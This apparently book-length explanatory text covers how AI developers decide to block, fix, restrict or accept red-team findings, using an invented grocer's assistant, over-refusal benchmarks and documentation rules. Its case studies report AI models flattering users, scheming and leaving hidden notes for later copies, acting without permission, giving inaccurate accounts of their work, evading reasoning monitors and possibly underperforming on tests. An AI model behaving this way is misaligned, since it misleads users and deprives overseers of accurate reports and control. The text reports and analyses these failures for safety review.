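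The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People see something they had not expected, accept it once for reasons that seem sound, and then treat it as the new standard. She argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, while the organisation's idea of what was acceptable shifted a little with each flight. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster company advised against flying in such cold weather, and their own managers overruled them.

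AI developers have many chances to make the same mistake, because a jailbreak that a company accepted in one version is easier to accept in the next, particularly if nobody has complained. Automated sorting could make the habit worse. Elastic's system requires more evidence for types of report that its engineers have usually rejected, and the company says this improved accuracy more than any other change. The rule saves a lot of work when the engineers were right, but if they had wrongly dismissed some type of flaw for years, the system would continue to do so.

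One remedy is to make every acceptance conditional. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification when the company accepts a model's residual risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the published risk report. Such rules force someone to revisit old decisions, though OpenAI offers no evidence that they have changed one. A new reviewer, who hasn't defended the earlier acceptance, may be more willing to overturn it.

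Reviewers should also ask whether anyone has looked for harm before they treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. Suppose the invented grocer released its assistant with the refund failure because the $50 limit kept each loss small, and then heard of no fraud for three months. Before anyone used this as a reason to raise the limit, someone would have to search the payment records for refunds issued without the required check. If nobody had looked, the lack of reports would be very weak evidence that no fraudster had found the weakness.

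## Deciding whether to block, fix, restrict or accept

After reviewers have rated a confirmed failure, someone has to decide whether to block the release, fix the failure, restrict the system or accept the risk. Each choice commits the company to something.

| Outcome | What happens to the release | What the decision-maker has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It waits | What will end the wait, and who will check |
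| Fix | It goes ahead while engineers repair the failure | The deadline, the retest, and what protects users until then |
| Restrict | It goes ahead with fewer features, topics or users | How the product enforces the limit, and when to lift it |
| Accept | It goes ahead unchanged | The reason, and what would reopen the decision |

A block usually involves a repair too, so it differs from a fix mainly in whether customers get the product before engineers finish the repair. The condition for lifting a block should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the company has met it. "Wait until the model is safer" is too vague. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused a large training run for future versions of its Astra model. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

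A restriction has to be built into the product. If a shop only adds a line to its terms of use asking customers not to rely on its assistant for allergen advice, the assistant will still give that advice when customers ask for it, and they will keep asking.

### A table of default decisions

A company can agree on default outcomes before it has seen any failures. The table below shows one possible set, which separates failures that happen by chance from those that attackers try to cause.

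| Harm | By chance, not expected within a year | By chance, expected within a year | Sought, but not worth an attacker's effort | Sought, and worth the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept, or fix after release | Accept | Accept, or fix after release |
| Moderate | Accept and monitor | Fix by a set date | Accept and monitor | Block |
| Severe | Restrict | Block | Restrict | Block |

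If a failure happens by chance, reviewers multiply the highest failure rate consistent with their tests by the number of times people will use the product. If an attacker has to cause the failure deliberately, reviewers compare what the attack costs with what it earns. That comparison doesn't work for attackers who want to kill people, so reviewers should instead ask whether a group with that aim could afford the attack. If a failure can happen both ways, reviewers apply the stricter of the two outcomes.

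When a moderate failure is likely to happen by chance, the company sets a deadline for repairing it, but it blocks the release if attackers would find the failure worth exploiting. Chance failures grow roughly in proportion to use, so the company can estimate its losses until the repair is ready. An attacker repeats whatever works and may tell others, so the losses could grow much faster than the engineers can work.

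If the company can remove the affected feature and release the rest, it can restrict the release instead of blocking it. Sometimes no restriction is possible for a severe but unlikely failure, and a company that never accepted such failures would release almost nothing. The most senior person available who is not responsible for the launch date should then decide whether to accept the failure.

A table like this can't settle where moderate harm ends and severe harm begins, so people who want a release may argue about the severity rating instead of the outcome. That argument is at least easier to follow because it concerns a specific claim about who could get hurt.

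### Severe harm and small probabilities

A simpler method would be to multiply the probability of each failure by the loss it would cause:

expected loss = probability × loss

The company would then fix the failures with the largest results. Suppose one failure is certain to cost $1,000 a year in small billing errors, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. Both have an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so the method treats them as equally important.

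The probability of a rare failure is usually the least reliable number in the review. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If the invented company's estimate were too low by that much, the true chance of the accident would be 1 in 200 and the expected loss would be $50,000. The company can't be underestimating the chance of the billing mistakes by that much, because it already knows they will happen.

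The company can also refund customers for the billing errors, but it can't undo a death. OpenAI considers something similar when it decides which dangerous capabilities to prepare for in advance. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm has to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

Small risks also add up across decisions, even when each decision looks reasonable to the person who signs it. Suppose a company accepts 200 unrelated failures over several years, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the coming year. The chance of at least one disaster in that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

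The best argument for averaging is that blocking a product can also lead to deaths. Suppose a shop's staff answer 1 in 5,000 allergen questions wrong, and an AI assistant would get only 1 in 20,000 wrong. If reviewers blocked the assistant because its mistakes could kill someone, customers would still rely on the staff, who make four times as many mistakes.

This is a strong argument when the company has measured the error rates of both its assistant and its staff. By the rule of three, the invented grocer would need about 15,000 clean conversations to say with 95% confidence that its assistant was no worse than its staff. It has run 3,000, so the assistant could still be wrong as often as once in 1,000 answers. The assistant may be safer than the staff, but the grocer can't yet use that as a reason to release it.

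### When reviewers are unsure

Uncertainty should matter more as the possible harm grows. The best estimate is good enough for a low-harm failure, because a mistake will do little damage. When a failure could be severe, the decision-maker should consider what would happen if it were as harmful and as frequent as the evidence allows.

OpenAI did roughly this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It applied the safeguards for High biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work involving Astra because the model "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.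 OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so that work was delayed less.

More testing is useful only if some result would change the decision. In the invented refund example, a fraudster would profit even at the lowest success rate that is plausible given the grocer's tests, so testing another thousand emails would make the estimate more precise without changing the decision. In the invented allergen example, 600 mixed-language questions answered without a failure would lower the upper limit to about one wrong answer a day. A mistake that might happen every day and might kill a customer is still unacceptable, so that test wouldn't change the decision either.

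A reviewer who blocks a release for "further testing" should name the question that the test will answer. Otherwise a cautious reviewer can hold a product indefinitely, since nobody can rule out every failure.

### The invented grocer's three decisions

The invented grocer accepts failure A, the insulting rhyme. The rhyme does little harm, customers have to work hard to produce it, and anyone could write one without the assistant. If the assistant insults a named employee or a customer's religion, the grocer will reconsider the failure.

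Failure B, the unauthorised refund, blocks the release until the refund tool enforces the check and a retest passes. To pass, the tool must reject every request that has no check on record, whichever route the payment would take. Testers should also send the original email at least 50 more times and confirm from the payment records that no money left the account. Finally, they should request some refunds that customers are entitled to, because a tool that refused every request would pass the other two tests.

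If the hypothetical grocer can't postpone the launch, it can release the assistant without the ability to issue refunds. Customers would have to wait for staff to approve their refunds, which is annoying but much safer than hoping fraudsters won't notice the weakness.

Failure C, the wrong allergen answer, calls for a restriction. The assistant will answer allergen questions only by quoting the allergen statement from the product's label data. If it can't tell which product the customer means, it will ask. If the product's record is missing, it will tell the customer to check the packet.

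This restriction could fail for the same reason as the original answer. If the software recognises allergen questions by looking for English words such as "peanut" and "allergy", it may miss a question that mixes two languages, and the assistant will answer freely again. A safer design would show the allergen statement beside every product the assistant mentions, whatever the customer asked, and would stop the assistant from making its own claims about ingredients. The invented grocer should test that design with mixed-language questions before releasing the assistant.

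### What a fix costs

The restriction has drawbacks. A parent who asks the invented grocer's assistant what to bake for a child with a nut allergy will get a list of labels when she wanted a recipe. And if a supplier changes a product's ingredients and nobody updates the record, the assistant will give every customer the same wrong answer, whereas the old failure seemed occasional. The grocer therefore needs someone to keep the records current, which may have been less urgent before.

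Filters create similar problems for legitimate users on a much larger scale. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful, and that a new filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it will stop 95 harmful ones and refuse 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. Refusing that many harmless requests would be unreasonable if the aim were to block rude poems, but easy to justify if it were to block instructions that could help someone make a nerve agent.

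Anthropic made such a trade when it widened the safety margin on Fable 5, which is the range of probably harmless requests that the model's filters block as a precaution. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests could help both attackers and defenders. The filters are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of the third, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and some ordinary debugging in the fourth. Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and Anthropic expects to lift the restriction on it once it can better limit access to people it trusts, but gives no date.

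Blocks and extra checks may hinder the people the company most wants to help. OpenAI warned at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that its extra checks could sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. If a blocked request delays a defender by an hour, a system may stay exposed for that hour.

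A developer can measure how often a block also stops harmless requests by testing harmful and harmless requests together. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 expert-written harmful prompts on weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it.

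Every harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the model's response would help someone act. Three judge models answer these questions by majority vote. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that it refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
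|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 54.89 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These models are old, but the pattern is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the five but refused about one harmless request in five. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing and gave by far the most dangerous help. A developer that looked only at the risk scores would have missed how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned away users with harmless requests.

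However, safety and usefulness don't trade off at a fixed rate. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, so a developer shouldn't assume that every refusal of a harmless request makes the system safer. Some of these refusals are mistakes that better training could remove.

The over-refusal score also understates the loss of helpfulness, because it counts only outright refusals. A vague, overcautious answer to a harmless question gets the same score as a good answer.

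The hypothetical grocer could use the same method and write a harmless counterpart to each of its attacks. For the fraudulent email, this would be a forwarded email from a customer who actually received spoiled fish. If a fix stops both the fraudster and the real customer, it needs more work.

### The GPT-4o update that felt off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI described its decision the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were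 good.

The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and it later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI had in effect accepted a failure without rating it. The testers' complaint was vague, while the favourable evidence was numerical and so easier to defend in a meeting. But those numbers didn't measure what the testers had complained about. Users may well prefer a model that flatters them, so the live comparison could hardly have shown that flattery was a problem. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and spent a few days turning them into a test.

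OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, which made a mistaken release less harmful than it would have been for a model whose weights anyone could download. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, and restoring the old version would not help anyone who had already acted on such encouragement. The company later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even without a precise measurement or when user comparisons looked good.

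### An outside tester advises against Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. The early version schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, either to the public or to Anthropic's own staff. Apollo saw the model try to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. The attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and many of the tests put the model in extreme situations.

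Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the document where a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. According to Anthropic, the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. The company changed the training, judged that it had largely solved the problem, and released the later version.

In effect, Anthropic blocked one version and fixed the problem in the next. This was a sensible response to Apollo's findings because the failures were potentially severe and Anthropic had identified a likely cause. The main public evidence that the fix was good enough comes from Anthropic's own tests. Apollo's advice applied only to the version it had tested, so it isn't evidence for or against the released model. The most convincing retest would have been one by Apollo, using new scenarios of its own choosing.

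### Jailbreaks below the threshold

OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, describe campaigns in which outside experts tried to get the models to help with biological weapons. Only some of the jailbreaks they submitted passed the threshold OpenAI had set for a serious finding.

Such a threshold keeps reviewers from blocking a release over every answer that a filter should have caught. Like a score for capability gain, it separates getting past a safeguard from getting something dangerous. But the company that wants to release the product also sets the threshold. A submission that falls just short can also still reveal a weakness that another attacker could build on, so reviewers should keep the failed submissions and look for techniques that several of them share.

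A finding above the threshold did not always delay a release. The GPT-5 card says that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and that OpenAI was still patching it. OpenAI chose to fix a potentially severe failure without blocking the release. That choice is defensible if the jailbreak was hard to find and the fix was nearly ready, but an outsider would need to know whether both were true to judge it.

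### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's safety team had found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

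These failures came up in ordinary tasks, without anyone attacking the model, so customers would probably have encountered them often. The harm they could do depends on the task. An assistant that overstates how much of a report it has proofread wastes someone's afternoon, while one that changes a company's payment system without permission and then misreports the change could do lasting damage.

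Inaccurate accounts also make the other failures harder to control. A user who gets a false report may not learn of an unauthorised action that they could otherwise have reversed. A company that released such a model and relied on customers' complaints could therefore miss failures, because the model would have misled the customers who needed to report them.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants its models to keep going when a task gets difficult, and Astra gave up less easily than earlier models, but a model that works harder to get around obstacles may also get around a limit that somebody set on purpose. The same change may therefore have caused both the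 improvement and the failure, which would make this a fix that created a new problem.

OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and then train with rewards for the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The plan is reasonable if the fault came from later training, but risky if it came from the base model.

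Blocks of this kind are rare. When OpenAI slowed work on the original Astra in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

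### How OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra ready

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1. By then it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It said that since GPT-6 Astra, a model has also had to pass an evaluation of its alignment (whether it does what people intend) before employees can use it.

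OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on the day of the release. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

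These findings are mixed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting, and GPT-6.2 did worse on one aspect of reporting than GPT-6, the model it replaced. GPT-6.2 may still have improved greatly on GPT-6.1, but the findings thezvi quotes compare it with GPT-6. OpenAI seems to have judged the remaining failures tolerable with more monitoring, so the decision was partly to accept them.

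thezvi objects to treating "about as well as last time" as good enough. If models are getting better at recognising tests, the same score may conceal worse behaviour, and a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The objection is persuasive, although it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 actually behaves worse outside tests. thezvi also suspects that the model recognised some biology tests and did worse on them as a result, but leaves open whether this was deliberate. A mixed set of scores is weak evidence for that, since models often improve on some tests and slip on others.

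OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to offer the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group. The company also made at least one late fix. It had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, but it found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

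One failure in biology is much better documented publicly, because an outside organisation found it and then retested the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes asking the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. SecureBio gained access on 26 October. It tested one version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model would refuse by itself. In this condition, the new model refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier Astra models had refused all of them.

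In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio counted this as a problem because the same advice might work for the dangerous sequence. The model's skill at the task had barely changed, so the drop in refusals was not harmless. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request with the filters still off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

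OpenAI was right to fix the failure rather than accept it, even though the versions with all the planned safeguards had refused every request from the beginning. An attacker might get past the filters, and OpenAI may switch them off for customers it trusts. The fix took a week, and SecureBio tested it on the same benchmark that had exposed the failure, so the model may have learned to refuse those requests without becoming as reliable on others.

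### How much outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and a company has more reason to describe a release it held back than a failure it accepted. The GPT-4o case became public because users noticed the flattery within days. A similar decision about a failure that users couldn't see might never have become public.

The cases therefore can't establish how often companies decide well, but they show that each outcome is possible, even close to a launch, and that a company may fix a failure that its filters already stop. The GPT-4o case is the most informative about bad decisions, because OpenAI admitted its mistake and explained the reasoning behind it, even though doing so made the company look worse.

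Independent measurements help a little. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios in which a model could score well without doing the task, the lowest rate of any model tested. This is encouraging, but cheating on a task differs from exceeding permissions or misreporting work. Readers should also know that Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, led OpenAI's safety committee when it became independent, though Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

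ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, source code and training data. California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has ruled on that claim, but if it is even partly right, the failures OpenAI had chosen to describe were a small share of the total.

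Under Apollo's access terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

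thezvi thinks this falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The terms are still a real improvement on a company's summary of its own tests, since readers will at least learn that something is missing. But OpenAI says the first assessments will concentrate on models during training and internal use. Whether a particular failure should have stopped a public release is a different question, and for now the company will mostly answer it alone.

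## What the written record should contain

Reviewers record each finding so that someone who wasn't involved can see what the reviewers knew, who made the decision and why, and can check whether the decision still makes sense. That person might be a government inspector or an engineer who wants to give the system a new tool. The original reviewer may also need the record a year later.

Reviewers should write the record while the case is still open. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of the most powerful models can follow to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It notes that the information behind a serious incident is often scattered, and that some of it may have disappeared by the time the company learns of the incident. Chatbot developers often change their models, standing instructions and filters, and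 once the old version is gone, nobody can rerun the attack on it.

### The fields of one record

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, standing instructions, filters, tools, permissions and settings in the test |
| Reproduction | The full attack or question, any files it used, and the steps in order |
| Attempts and successes | Both numbers, and whether the repeats differed from one another |
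| Verdicts | The judge's score and cutoff, then each person's verdict on compliance and on harm |
| Harm | Who could be hurt, how badly and how many, with the evidence |
| Likelihood | The estimate, its range, and what it assumes about users or attackers |
| Safeguards relied on | Each measure that the decision depends on, and the test that showed it works |
| Decision | Block, fix, restrict or accept, with the reason |
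| Accepted by | The person who accepted the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards, and the date |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why |
| Conditions | What has to be true before release, and what has to stay true afterwards |
| Expiry | The date on which the decision lapses unless someone renews it |
| Reopening events | What would make the company look at the case again |

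The record should include the number of attempts as well as successes, because "it worked once" could describe an attack that succeeded on its only try or one that failed 4,999 other times. It should also include the automated judge's verdict alongside the human ones, so that the developer can measure how often the judge is wrong without relabelling anything. If the harm rating depends on capability gain, the record should list the tools reviewers used for comparison and the date they tried them.

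The safeguards field is especially useful when the product changes later, because someone who wants to loosen a filter or raise a spending limit needs to find every decision that relied on it. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a privacy group's summary of US government guidance, includes advice to keep a database of system changes, with the reason for each one and how the developer tested it. If the finding records name safeguards consistently, software can compare them with that database and reopen the affected cases.

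The record should name one person who accepted the risk, even if a committee advised them, because "the team agreed" doesn't show whom to ask about the decision. The dissent field should include the objector's reasons, because they often contain a checkable prediction. If an engineer wrote that customers would find a jailbreak within a month, the company can check after a month whether they did.

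When reviewers accept a failure, the record should list the events that would reopen the decision, to cover the changes they can foresee, and an expiry date, to cover the rest. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI developers, has the company run lighter tests before it gives a model new tools or expands access to new teams. Those are also good times to review earlier decisions to accept failures.

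### Two invented records

The invented grocer accepted failure A, the insulting rhyme, and restricted its assistant because of failure C, the wrong allergen answer. Its records might look like this:

| Field | Invented failure A | Invented failure C |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 0.9 | Assistant version 0.9 |
| Reproduction | Full transcript of the role-play | The tester's two-language question, word for word |
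| Attempts and successes | 1 success in 50 repeats | 1 wrong answer to a tester; none in 3,000 replays of ordinary conversations |
| Verdicts | Judge: success. Two readers: complied, almost harmless | No judge score. Food-safety specialist: the assistant said a product with peanuts had none |
| Harm | Low. Mild embarrassment, and anyone could write such a rhyme | Severe. Could kill a customer with an allergy |
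| Likelihood | About 2% per attempt (95% interval: 0.1% to 11%), after a long conversation | Unknown. Before the restriction, up to about 20 wrong answers a day |
| Safeguards relied on | None | The assistant shows the label's allergen statement and makes no claims of its own about ingredients |
| Decision | Accept, because the harm is low and the rhyme takes effort to produce | Restrict, because a wrong answer could kill and the tests can't rule out one a day |
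| Accepted by | Head of customer safety | Head of customer safety |
| Dissent | None | The food-safety specialist wanted to send every customer to the packet, because label data may be out of date |
| Conditions | None | Before release, no wrong answers to 600 mixed-language questions. Afterwards, a named employee keeps the label data current |
| Expiry | 12 months after release | 3 months after release |
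| Reopening events | The assistant insults a named employee or a customer's religion | Any wrong allergen answer, a new language, or a change to how the assistant gets label data |

A real record would also give the names, dates and full settings. Failure C gets a shorter expiry period because a mistake about it would do far more harm.

The likelihood entry for failure C describes the invented assistant only before the restriction. After the restriction, much of the remaining risk comes from wrong label data, and nobody has measured how common that is. The grocer could check the records of 300 randomly chosen products against their packets. If every record matched, the rule of three would put the share of wrong records at no more than about 1%. In a shop with 5,000 products, that could still mean 50 wrong records, so the specialist's objection should be answered before release.

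### "Edge case, won't fix"

A busy team might close a finding with "edge case, won't fix", an entry that would fit any of the invented grocer's three failures. "Edge case" suggests that the failure is rare but leaves out the number of tries and how much harm the failure could do. "Won't fix" gives a decision without a reason, a name or an end date.

The missing information matters most when something changes. Suppose the invented grocer had accepted its refund failure because the $50 limit kept each loss small, but had recorded only this entry. A year later, a manager who wants to raise the limit to $5,000 checks the old findings and sees that the case was closed, but not that the limit was the reason. If fraud follows, nobody can tell whether the reviewer misjudged the success rate, assumed that fraudsters wouldn't find the weakness, or never thought about fraud.

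A trivial failure doesn't need a long record. For the invented rhyme, the grocer could write: "Accepted. Insulting rhyme about the shop, 1 in 50 after a long role-play, harmless. Reopen if it targets a person." Even with a name, two dates and a link to the transcript, this note takes perhaps a minute longer to write than "edge case, won't fix" and is far more useful.

### What the EU Code requires

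Rules for AI developers mostly concern the risk of a whole model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to define what would make each systemic (very large-scale) risk acceptable, usually with measurable tiers of capability. In METR's template, a model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

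The company must then leave a safety margin that accounts for tests that didn't bring out everything the model can do, safeguards that attackers might get past, and improvements in the model after the assessment. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and doesn't set its size, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both claim to have followed the Code.

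Before release, the company describes its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. In it, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report covers the whole model, but its contents are similar to those of a good record of a single finding.

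The company's Model Report must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a systemic risk, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Random samples are a good safeguard against a company showing only its best results, but five is very few. If the invented grocer drew five of its 2,000 attempts at random, it would have only about a 23% chance of including any of the 100 real failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would usually need to.

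The company must update the report if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has been involved in a near miss. It must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. It must also record its key decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. A decision to accept a serious jailbreak should count as one, although the Code doesn't state this explicitly.

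### What the American rules require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires less detail. According to the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the largest developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part when they release a new model. The public will therefore learn about an individual finding only if the developer chooses to mention it in a summary. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

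SB 53 also contains a version of the capability-gain test. It excludes risk from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its own weak safeguards by showing that a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a failure in a red-team test will rarely qualify. For example, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts as an incident if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but not if the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is reasonable, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests, but it means the state may never hear about the result.

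The first version of New York's RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), went further. It told large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. They would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

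The replacement text in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no such requirement in its transparency section and calls for the same kinds of summaries as California. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact and gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. But the loss is considerable for anyone who wants to check a particular finding, because nobody can repeat a test from a summary.

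The guidance that comes closest to covering individual findings is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and its companion playbook from NIST, the US standards agency. In the *Manage* section, NIST suggests that organisations document their residual risks, mark which ones they have accepted, transferred to someone else or only slightly reduced, and tell the companies and people who use the system about its known limitations. A grocer could follow this advice, whereas the EU Code and the two state laws are aimed at developers of very powerful models. But the advice is so brief that a company could follow much of it by writing "accepted" beside each risk. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

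### Why a company might avoid writing things down

Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting a model's risks because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote the warning, suspect that this fear is one reason some companies don't respond to reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This case doesn't show why nobody answered, because an overworked team might also have failed to reply.

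Records can also protect a company. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can show this much more easily with dated records of what it knew than with only its employees' memories. Careful companies therefore gain more from good records than careless ones do, which is a good reason for the law to require them of both.

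### What developers publish

The best-known public records are system cards. A card covers a whole model and usually reports results as rates, with some examples. Some cards also include single findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version, a valuable example of published dissent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 card disclosed a jailbreak that the company was still patching. But system cards generally don't list every failure that the company accepted, with the reason and the name of the person who accepted it.

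Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026 with a rewrite of its safety policy. They are better suited to explaining why the company considers its overall level of risk acceptable. They focus even less on individual findings, because they cover broad threats and the safeguards against them.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, is a useful example of how to record findings. To see what an attacker might achieve, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them, and it asked outside experts to review the method. The paper lists the experts' recommendations and whether OpenAI adopted them, so readers can see the advice the company turned down, which a summary of "feedback from experts" would have left out.

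Those recommendations were mostly about how to test the models, not which failures to accept. But a developer could use the same format for serious findings, with one row for each that lists what the reviewers recommended, what the developer did, and why.

### How an accepted failure enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers did.

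The hypothetical grocer's main claim might be that its assistant is safe enough to serve customers. It could support this with three smaller claims: the assistant pays no refund without the required check, gives no false information about allergens, and does no other serious harm.

An accepted failure is evidence against one of these claims. The invented rhyme counts against the third, and the grocer can answer that it harms almost nobody. The wrong allergen answer is more serious because it disproves the second claim as it stood. The grocer has to replace that claim with a new one, that the assistant only repeats the label data and that the data is correct. The safety case should make it obvious that letting the assistant answer freely again would invalidate this new claim, which the main argument depends on.

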